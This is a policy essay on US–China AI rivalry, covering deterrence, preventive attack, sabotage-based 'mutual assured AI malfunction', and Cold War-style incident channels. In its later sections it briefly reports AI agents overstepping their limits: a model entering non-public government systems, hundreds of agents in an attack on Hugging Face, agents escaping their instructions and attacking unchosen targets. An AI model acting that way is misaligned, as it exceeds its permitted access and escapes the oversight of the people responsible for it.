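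Aschenbrenner instead proposed that the United States and its allies keep a healthy lead, ideally about two years, and use part of it to work on safety. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits. He wrote that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. China's best downloadable model was about three months behind in December 2026, so on the public evidence the US lead is closer to the two months he feared than to the two years he recommended.

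### Chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit

The US administration in 2026 also treats its lead as protection, but it is willing to talk to China while trying to keep that lead. When Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader dialogue, in which the two countries would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

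Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. That Monday, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for chips in such data centres and took effect on the day of the meeting. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published after the meeting, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said the competition would not affect the two leaders' agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. China can still buy Nvidia's H200 chip with a licence, but Bessent said it had ordered few while trying to build its own.

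Bessent makes a more modest argument than Aschenbrenner. He was defending a lead that helps against hacking today, and the administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Even so, the week fits Gray's prediction fairly well. The governments agreed on matters that required little sacrifice, but on chips, where a concession would have required much more, one of them moved to widen its lead. The alert channel could still prove important in an accident, as the 1963 hotline was meant to.

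The Cambridge approach does not require rivals to stop competing, so it is compatible with competition on chips. But chip controls would make any future agreement safer for the United States and riskier for China. With fewer chips, China would need longer to break out of the agreement, and longer to respond if the United States broke out. The more effective the controls are, the more dangerous it is for China to trust an American promise of restraint.

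### Whether advantage brings safety

The Cambridge reply to all these critics is that an advantage large enough to make a rival fear for its survival may put the side that holds it in more danger. Multiple warheads are a good test of this claim because the United States began with a clear lead in them. In the roundtable that Mahnken introduced, Jasen Castillo recalls that the Nixon administration signed SALT I counting on this lead. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was putting multiple warheads on its larger land-based missiles, and American officials worried that their own missiles were vulnerable. Kieninger calls Nixon and Kissinger's choice "self-defeating power". An American who accepts this history might still answer that the mistake was failing to keep the lead.

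Castillo also doubts that a partial escape from mutual vulnerability would have been safe, because it would give both governments a reason to strike first in a crisis. Green answers that this danger gives superiority its value in bargaining, since a rival who fears that Washington might strike has reason to back down. He concedes that nobody can know in advance how much superiority is enough.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the same reasoning to the AI race, accepting the racers' own premises. If the first superintelligence would defeat every rival, a rival that saw it coming would have a strong reason to attack or sabotage the project. If progress is gradual, other countries can keep up and the race has no decisive winner. Stronger security does not solve the problem, because rivals can keep pace with a project that leaks and have more reason to use force against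 one they cannot copy. Aschenbrenner himself acknowledged that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", at least initially.

The reply has limits, because a government might accept the danger if it thought the alternative was worse. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they hold back. They regard the two outcomes as equally disastrous. A government that cares only about its survival would then build the superintelligence despite the risk. But if inspections or some other assurance cut the 20 percent to 5, American leaders would be safer holding back, and they would not have to trust China or stop competing with it elsewhere.

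## Could fear of a rival's AI breakthrough start a war?

The American leaders in Katzke and Futerman's example were choosing whether to build a superintelligence. A government that expects to lose the race could instead attack the frontrunner before it finishes. The Cambridge school's account of how fear alone can cause a war explains part of this danger, but most of it comes from a different kind of fear.

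### The householder and the burglar

Schelling's "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", a 1958 RAND paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a man who hears a noise at night, takes his gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the man is about to shoot, or because he thinks the man means no harm but expects him to fire. Each could kill the other only in self-defence. Schelling asked whether a temptation to attack that was too weak to matter on its own could grow as each side worried about the other's worries.

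An example with two countries shows when it could. It is only an illustration, not Schelling's own model. Each country either waits or strikes. Let *W* be what a country gets if both wait, *F* what it gets if it strikes while the other waits, *M* if both strike, and *S* if it waits while the other strikes. If *p* is the chance that the other strikes, waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*W* + *pS* and striking is worth (1 − *p*)*F* + *pM*. Striking pays when

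*p* > (*W* − *F*) / ((*W* − *F*) + (*M* − *S*)).

A country loses *W* − *F* by attacking a rival that would have left it alone, and it gains *M* − *S* by attacking instead of waiting when the rival does attack.

Suppose both countries keep their missiles well hidden, so that *W* = 0, *F* = −20, *M* = −90 and *S* = −100. Striking is the better choice only if the chance of an enemy attack is above 2/3. Now suppose the missiles stand in the open, where an attacker can destroy many of them. *F* rises to −10 and *M* to −50, and the threshold falls to 1/6.

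A false radar warning might lead country A to think there is a 20 percent chance that country B will attack. A would wait if its missiles were hidden, but would do better to strike if they were exposed. B's planners can work this out, so in that case B would have an overwhelming reason to strike too, even though neither country's aims had changed.

Governments have seldom gone to war because they feared an imminent attack. In a 1995 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter found three such pre-emptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. These wars may have been rare partly because governments worked hard to protect their forces. Even so, this record provides little evidence that mutual suspicion often starts wars by itself.

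### Why a breakthrough is a motive for preventive attack

Unlike a missile, which can arrive within half an hour, a model still in training cannot destroy anything. If an American company came close to superintelligence, Chinese leaders would fear what the United States could do to them in a year or five years, not an attack that evening. In the formula, *p* is then close to zero, so striking makes sense only if *F* is greater than *W*, which means the government prefers a war it starts to the peace it expects. Jervis's complaint that arms control theory left out the value of peace therefore matters more for AI than for missiles.

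In his chapter of RAND's 2025 volume on the AI race, political scientist Karl Mueller identifies preventive attack as the most relevant path to war. He lists what enthusiasts think the winner of the race might gain: weapons that nobody can defend against, a shield against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the power to manipulate other countries' politics. He adds that the winner might also attack, to keep others from catching up.

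A frightened government could try to bargain instead of attacking. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which builds on earlier work by James Fearon, explains why they may fail to reach one. If power is about to shift sharply and quickly, the rising country cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength.

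Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. Today each has an even chance of winning, so a war now is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to country A. Next year B will have a breakthrough that cuts A's chance of winning to 10 percent, and A will have to accept a settlement worth about 10, so A does better by attacking now. B would rather promise A 45 and keep 55 than fight for 40. But nobody will be able to hold B to that promise next year, when it can get about 90. If the breakthrough cut A's chance only to 42 percent, A would wait, because it could expect a settlement worth about 42.

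In this example, A attacks when the share it expects to lose is larger than the cost of war. That cost would be far above 10 if both countries had nuclear weapons. If it were 60, a war now would be worth −10 to A, and A would wait even if the breakthrough left it with nothing. In the same RAND volume, Fearon argues that AI will not end this nuclear restraint, and he concludes that China making the breakthrough first would justify fewer extreme measures than many Americans suppose. Anyone who expects AI to let a country disarm a nuclear rival would disagree. A cyberattack or sabotage might also cost the attacker much less than a war.

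Schelling's reciprocal fear still applies to the release of new systems. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the word "preemption" for launching an unfinished and unsafe system because the rival might deploy its own first. Each government knows that the other is building something, so *p* is no longer close to zero. A government that thought its own system was dangerous could still release it, only because it suspected the other was about to do the same.

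### How racing invites an attack

Katzke and Futerman fear attacks that would come before anyone had a superintelligence to use. They call these attacks pre-emptive, but in the sense used here they are preventive. They concede that a full nuclear war with the United States would be as bad for China as an American superintelligence. China would therefore attack only if it thought it could keep the fighting limited. It might use cyberattacks, or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories. Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear war, so Chinese leaders might bet that it would hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore think non-nuclear options make an attack more likely.

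They describe three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and find fault with each. Its rivals might not realise how much superintelligence matters, but then the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might conceal its progress, but rivals can watch power consumption, construction sites, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

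The rivalry in late 2026 looks most like the last case. China's best downloadable model is about three months behind, so Chinese leaders have little reason to think they have lost. American chip controls are meant to widen the gap. If they succeed, they will also weaken one of Beijing's reasons not to attack.

Mueller suggests that China might instead be content to let the Americans make the breakthrough first, then copy it and trust itself to make better use of it. Katzke and Futerman leave out this possibility. A government with that plan would want spies inside American laboratories, so bombing the laboratories would be counterproductive. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control what an American company had built.

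Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to transformative AI, in which players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is some evidence that people who expect AI to be transformative can see falling behind as a reason for war. But the players were not risking their own cities, and the designers had decided in advance how powerful the technology would be.

The two writers then describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, both racing 1, and holding back alone 0. The formula for striking first also applies to this choice. With these numbers, a government should race only if it thinks the chance that the other is racing is above 8/9. They therefore believe inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

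The result depends heavily on the 10. As with Martin and Kelly's argument, a government that valued racing alone above restraint would race whatever it expected the other to do. Katzke and Futerman's case should therefore convince only leaders who believe that the winner of a race would probably lose control of its AI, fight a war or wreck its own political system.

Another RAND model, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from less friendly assumptions. When the United States and China play the game only once, they end up sabotaging each other, and adding the option of pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Cooperation could become possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI systems that escape control.

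### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that governments will want to attack a rival's AI project, and propose using that threat as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a country's survival whether the rival loses control of a dangerous system or keeps control of an overwhelming one, so the threatened country will act rather than wait.

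"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. The paper expects the threatened country to start with espionage and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run so that the model comes out faulty. If that failed, the country could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. Because each country knows the other could do this, a government would expect its own attempt at a monopoly to fail, and so would not try. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

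To keep this deterrence stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make clear in advance which acts would bring which responses, so that nobody mistakes a minor cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people. Schelling described two vulnerable populations as an exchange of hostages, and here the hostages are computers. Their vulnerability partly solves Powell's problem. The leading country cannot make a believable promise about what it will do with superintelligence, but it can leave its project where the other side could destroy it.

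### Objections to MAIM

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND reply published within days, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They also doubted that either country could carry it out, since each has hundreds of AI-related sites and neither could hit them all without nuclear weapons. Supporters of MAIM can answer that a saboteur only has to spoil the other country's most advanced project, not shut down its whole AI industry. That answer works if one project is far ahead of the rest, but less well if several companies are close to the same goal, as they are in both countries today.

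Timing is a harder problem, because nothing visible distinguishes an ordinary new model from a bid for dominance. Suppose one in fifty large training runs is such a bid, and American intelligence correctly flags 90 percent of these but also 10 percent of ordinary runs. Of a thousand Chinese runs, it would flag 18 dangerous ones and 98 harmless ones. If Washington attacked on every warning, it would be wrong about five times in six. If it waited until it was sure, the Chinese project might already be strong enough to block the attack. The RAND writers think this would give the faster side a veto. They also fear that both governments would watch each other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

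AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also rests its case on this point, arguing that countries will find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM assumes. *Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers this by recommending openness about AI projects. But a government that trusted its rival enough to open its own laboratories to inspection would have less need to threaten that rival.

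Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND writers, later made a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. MAD kept the peace because neither country could destroy the other's forces by striking first, but he argues that MAIM makes first strikes the ordinary means of enforcement. Putting nuclear weapons in hardened silos or submarines makes both sides safer, whereas hardening a data centre weakens the threat that MAIM relies on to restrain its owner.

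Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres that a rival could wreck without killing many people, while Mazarr wants them dispersed, defended and hard to destroy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better security might make covert sabotage and cyberattack impossible, leaving missiles as the only threat under MAIM. This may happen even if neither government wants it, because companies already have commercial reasons to guard their models against theft.

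Supporters say that these critics mistake self-defence for aggression. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that seeking total dominance through superintelligence is coercive, and that threatening to sabotage the attempt only preserves a balance. It also points out that military cyber commands already routinely prepare to disrupt their rivals' technology. This strongly supports MAIM as a description of how the two governments will behave, since they probably will spy on and interfere with each other's AI projects whether or not anyone endorses a theory of it. It does not show that the interference will stay within agreed bounds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that something like MAIM may arise by default, but expresses considerable uncertainty about how stable it would be.

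Deterrence also depends on what the other side believes. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction that China will attack into steps and gives about a 70 percent chance to the first, roughly that Chinese leaders will recognize the danger in time. If two further steps each had the same chance, the chance of all three would be about 34 percent. A deterrent that works only if the other side shares a speculative theory about technology is weaker than one that relies on the known effects of a hydrogen bomb.

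### Leaders' beliefs and three ways to prevent an attack

Mueller bases his analysis on the argument that decisions about war depend less on the actual speed of AI progress than on what leaders think about it. A breakthrough that would never have given anyone dominance could still cause an attack if a frightened government thought it would. He also stresses that a motive isn't enough to start a war, because governments often want to attack and then decide it isn't worth it. His paper is about that second judgment.

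He groups the ways to prevent an attack into three kinds. A country can hide, harden or spread out its AI industry so that an attack would probably fail. It can threaten to retaliate, so that even a successful attack would leave the attacker worse off. Or it can reassure its rival by sharing technology or its benefits, so that the rival has less to fear from waiting.

A simple calculation, which is not Mueller's, illustrates how these work. Let *s* be the chance that an attack would stop the rival's project, *L* the loss that leaders expect if nobody stops it, and *c* the loss they expect from attacking, including retaliation. Leaders expect to lose less by attacking when *s* × *L* is greater than *c*.

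| Situation | *s* | *L* | *c* | *s* × *L* | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 60% | 50 | 15 | 30 | Yes |
| Rival protects its project | 20% | 50 | 15 | 10 | No |
| Rival threatens retaliation | 60% | 50 | 35 | 30 | No |
| Rival offers reassurance | 60% | 20 | 15 | 12 | No |
| Cheap cyberattack on a protected project | 5% | 50 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes |

Mueller himself points out the weakness of relying on protection shown in the last row. An attack that takes almost no resources is worth trying even if it will probably fail, and some attacks on AI need only a few hackers or one bribed employee. The threat of retaliation also works badly against such attacks, because the attacker may expect to stay anonymous. A corrupted training run might look like a mistake by the engineers, whereas a bombing raid on American data centres would leave no doubt about who sent it. Mueller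 thinks the ability to trace covert attacks is clearly desirable, and that many measures to make an AI industry more resilient would pose little or no threat to a rival, although they may reduce the industry's efficiency somewhat.

Retaliation in kind may also fail to deter a country that is losing the race, because that country may accept losing its own AI projects if the leader loses a better one. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something worse than a matching attack, and the rival might not believe that the leader would carry out such a threat over a few damaged servers.

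Reassurance between the United States and China is difficult, and Mueller does not expect quick results. A country's reputation changes slowly, and foreign officials will notice whatever confirms their suspicions. Some of the measures also work against each other. A country cannot make its data centres both safe from attack and vulnerable enough to reassure its rival, and sharing technology may make the rival better at attacking.

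His advice to a country that is ahead includes not overselling what AI will do, since each boast raises the rival's estimate of *L*. He expects this advice to be ignored, because companies seeking investment have an incentive to boast and are more vocal about AI than the government. In 2026 the government was boasting too. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" gives Chinese leaders reason to think that losing would be very bad for them.

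*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that raise or lower the pressure to attack. Import AI, a newsletter that covered the paper, summed up the answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". The newsletter pointed out that people who think AI may soon transform the balance of power want governments to understand this, but the officials they persuade may become more willing to use force. It still favoured telling officials, because a government that had heard nothing until a rival's breakthrough was nearly complete would have to react within days, with little understanding of what was happening.

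A RAND exercise suggests that American officials would reason the same way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants, with someone playing the national security adviser, had to recommend a response to a crisis over advanced AI. Those who thought that the first country to build it would have a lasting advantage urged more aggressive action. The exercise does not show what a president would do, but the participants' disagreement came from different beliefs about the prize, as Mueller's theory would predict.

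### RAND's proposals of 2026

In 2026 RAND analysts published two plans for getting through the AI transition without relying on threats of sabotage. Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he adds better intelligence about Chinese programmes, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and a large effort to make American society harder to damage.

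The plan depends on a prediction that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than others, so no single moment will give one country the chance to dominate. In Powell's terms, Mazarr expects the balance to shift too slowly for a preventive war to make sense. He also finds the evidence on China favourable, because most accounts describe Chinese experts who expect a long contest over putting AI to use and see no moment of defeat approaching. He expects the real trouble to come from separate incidents, including AI systems causing harm without anyone's instructions. In September, Amodei described one such incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked computers nobody had chosen as targets.

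Mazarr's forecast is the weak part of his plan, as he partly recognises. He says that if one threshold turned out to matter more than the others, both sides' calculations could change. A promise not to attack would then become harder to keep just when it was needed, for the reason Powell gave.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to ride out a rival's breakthrough in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. To nuclear planners, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop the means to counter new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. Their strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down, and they present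 it as worth following whatever course the technology takes.

This approach directly reduces the shift in power. In the example of the commitment problem, A attacked because B's breakthrough would cut A's chance of winning from 50 to 10 percent. If A could prepare well enough to keep a 42 percent chance, it would have no reason to attack and would not need to trust B. But A must prepare against weapons nobody has invented. China might also see American preparations as a shield that would let the United States attack, as Cold War planners saw missile defence.

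Some people in Washington still consider stopping China by force or sabotage. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by CNAS, a defence research institute, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to prevent China from developing AGI. It also advises preparing to steal the technology if China develops it first. Yet CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into wealth and weapons at a reasonable cost. If that is right, the losing country would have time to catch up after a breakthrough, by theft or otherwise, which weakens the case for intervening beforehand.

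### Preventive attacks that governments considered

The nuclear age is the closest test of these arguments, because governments repeatedly watched a rival get close to a weapon they feared. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, famous as a pacifist, favoured threatening the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. The United States held a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it this way. Some American officers argued publicly for preventive war, but NSC-68, a major strategy review in 1950, rejected it.

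In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways to stop China from building a nuclear bomb, including air strikes and sabotage by agents. Kennedy's envoy raised the matter in Moscow, but Khrushchev showed no interest in joint action. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify the political damage and military risk of an attack. It also concluded that bombing would probably only delay the bomb, since planners could not be sure they knew of every site. President Johnson's advisers decided that September to let the test go ahead, and China exploded its first bomb in October. In the table's terms, they had judged *L* to be modest, *s* uncertain and *c* high.

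Five years later, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, Soviet officials sounded out foreign governments about attacking China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack either, though China had only a small arsenal at the time.

Governments did attack in other cases. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel had earlier damaged Iranian centrifuges with a computer worm, Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010 and did not lead to war. This record suggests that any attack on American or Chinese AI would probably be covert, like Stuxnet, because both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The peaceful outcome of Stuxnet is less reassuring, because Iran could not respond with anything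 comparable, while the United States or China could.

All these governments could also live with the result of holding back, or thought they could. Mueller points out that Japan's leaders thought otherwise in 1941. The United States had cut off the oil that the Japanese navy ran on, and each month of waiting left the navy weaker. Japan's leaders attacked the United States despite its much larger economy, although some of them doubted they could win a long war. Like the oil embargo, American chip controls are meant to weaken the other side over time. But they slow one industry and leave China's economy and nuclear forces working, and most reports of official thinking in Beijing describe people who expect to do well by waiting.

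## Transparency between rivals, from Open Skies to AI incident alerts

If decisions about war depend on what leaders believe, correcting their beliefs is one way to prevent an unwanted war. In the surprise-attack model, well-hidden missiles raise how likely an enemy attack must be to justify striking first. A hotline or an advance notice can instead correct a frightened government's estimate of how likely an attack is. The United States and the Soviet Union tried such measures for more than thirty years, and in September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to try one for AI. In the Cold War, information usually calmed a government when it explained an alarming event, but it could have the opposite effect when it revealed which side was weaker.

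### Open Skies and the conference on surprise attack

On July 21, 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Each could then see that the other was not preparing a surprise attack. Khrushchev rejected the idea as spying. A Soviet diplomat in Washington could already buy maps and read the American defence budget, so Moscow would have revealed far more than it learned. Soviet secrecy also hid how few long-range weapons the country had.

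The United States photographed Soviet territory without Soviet consent, using U-2 spy planes from July 1956 until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960, and satellites from that August. The pictures eased American fears of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after absorbing an attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. The following spring, Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba. Many historians think his reasons included the exposure of Soviet weakness and an American first-strike plan he had learned about.

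The 1958 Geneva conference on surprise attack, which set Schelling and others thinking, failed for a related reason. Experts from five Western and five communist countries met from November 10 to December 18. The Western experts wanted a technical discussion of which weapons could deliver a surprise attack and how inspectors might monitor them. The Soviet side offered observation posts at railway junctions and ports, and some aerial photography, but tied them to cuts in foreign troops in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in both German states. Western delegates said that experts could not settle such political questions. The two sides never agreed on what they were there to discuss, and they did not meet again after the December break.

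Each side had asked to see, or to remove, what it feared most. Even if the conference had succeeded, a list of missile sites detailed enough to reassure one side would also have been a list of targets. That problem eased in the 1960s, when both countries put missiles in hardened silos and submarines, because disclosing forces is less dangerous when a rival cannot destroy them.

### The hotline, the sea and the exercise calendar

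During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. According to Lawfare, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that his embassy gave its cables to a telegraph messenger and prayed that he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. On June 20, 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, and it opened on August 30. It used teletype because written messages gave translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think.

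The hotline proved useful in the Six-Day War of 1967. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to explain the flights to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, so that Moscow would not think the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer. The hotline carried threats as well as explanations, but both governments at least knew what the other was saying.

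Soviet and American ships routinely followed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1967 Soviet ships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 25, 1972, required captains to keep clear of one another's formations, refrain from simulating attacks and use agreed signals. Each side also gave several days' warning of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from the two navies met privately each year to review them. Dangerous encounters became rarer, but the agreement did not prevent deliberate ones. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to dispute their right to be there.

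Large exercises were a third source of fear, because an army can use one to hide preparations for an invasion. Soviet-led forces had done so before entering Czechoslovakia in 1968. In Stockholm in September 1986, 35 governments agreed to give 42 days' notice of any exercise in Europe with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to exchange calendars of the next year's exercises. The host had to invite foreign observers once an exercise reached 17,000 troops. A government that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, which the host could not refuse and which had to begin within 36 hours. American officers made the first such inspection near Minsk in August 1987. Moscow had never before accepted inspections on its own soil that it could not refuse, and it agreed to much more intrusive ones in the INF Treaty that December.

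The rules could not stop a government that had decided to attack. In February 2022 Ukraine used the successor to the Stockholm rules to ask Russia why its troops were massing on the border. Russia did not answer, and invaded later that month. Its silence was still evidence, since a country running an ordinary exercise could easily have answered.

### How confidence-building differs from arms control

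All these measures were arms control by the Cambridge school's broad definition, because enemies cooperated on military matters to make war less likely. Many later writers, including Lonergan, use the term only for agreements that limit forces. She argues that the new US–China arrangements are not AI arms control, because they would not restrain either country's innovation or change the balance of power between them, and they have no means of enforcement or verification. She prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

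The Cold War cases don't all fit her description neatly. The hotline does, but the Incidents at Sea agreement bound both navies to rules of conduct, and the Stockholm rules came with inspections. None of the three required a government to give up a ship or a tank. Unlike limits on forces, confidence-building measures change what each government thinks its rival is doing, not what the rival is able to do. Governments accept these measures more easily than limits on forces, but the measures help only if the danger comes from a mistake.

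### The cargo ship and the September agreement

American forces nearly made such a mistake in the spring of 2026. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a CNN report of September 18, says that analysts at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that the technology world missed this danger because it was preoccupied with imaginary doomsdays.

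Two days after the CNN report, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Neither government has connected the proposal to the ship, and such a system probably would not have helped. Washington could have asked Beijing what was on board, but it would have expected a denial whether or not the report was true, so asking would have helped less than the analyst's rereading of the report did.

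During Xi's state visit that week, the two countries agreed to set up a regular dialogue and the incident channel. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported a first session of the talks before the visit was over. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said in *Urgent* (2026) that the talks were for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House described the same plan but called the technology "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

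Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. In November he said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. Others in the administration were warier. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who supported dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance".

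The Shenzhen summit on November 19 produced little on the channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules there while Xi called for U.S.-China coordination on safety. In the remarks AsiaOne carried two days later, Bessent presented human control of military decisions as a major achievement of the trip and gave no details about incident alerts. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session of the dialogue as due that month, so the leaders' meeting apparently did not count as one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

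### What the two governments have left open

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out at once that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. These questions were still unanswered in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments also hadn't said who would staff the line or what either side should do after an alert. The Cold War arrangements had settled these points.

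| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What justifies a message? | Any emergency, as the leaders judge it | Breaches of listed rules, and planned dangerous activities | A "serious incident", undefined |
| Who handles it? | Round-the-clock operators and translators in both capitals | Naval attachés | Not announced |
| What follows? | A reply from the other leader | Private review by both navies each year | Not announced |

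Two events from the summer show how much depends on the definition of a serious incident. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. In July, an attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 OpenAI agents. Neither event hurt China, and a rule that covered only threats to the other country would have left both out. But Chinese officials would surely want to know that American agents had escaped their instructions. China also sees AI partly as a risk to the Communist Party's own security, as Lonergan notes, so its list of serious incidents might include some that Washington would regard as free speech.

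Chinese commentary has been more specific than the official statements. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the November session to settle what counts as a major risk, which events to report, how quickly, and with what information. It also called for consequences for a government that failed to report. Such consequences would go beyond Lonergan's voluntary measures, and they would be difficult to apply because Beijing would first have to learn of an incident that Washington had not reported.

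Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report a more modest proposal from Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University. He wants named contact points, classes of incident and emergency procedures. He thinks the two countries don't need to trust each other first and only have to admit that they share some weaknesses. Lim and Kok also point out that the plan leaves out the private sector, although companies would know about most incidents before any government did.

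China's record with hotlines is poor. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. They had similar trouble in 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and in 2023 China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. This is partly because Beijing objects to American patrols near its coast and does not want to make them safer. *Call me maybe*, a study of hotlines, reports great uncertainty about how much they help in a crisis, and warns that existing lines might fail in the nuclear war they are supposed to limit.

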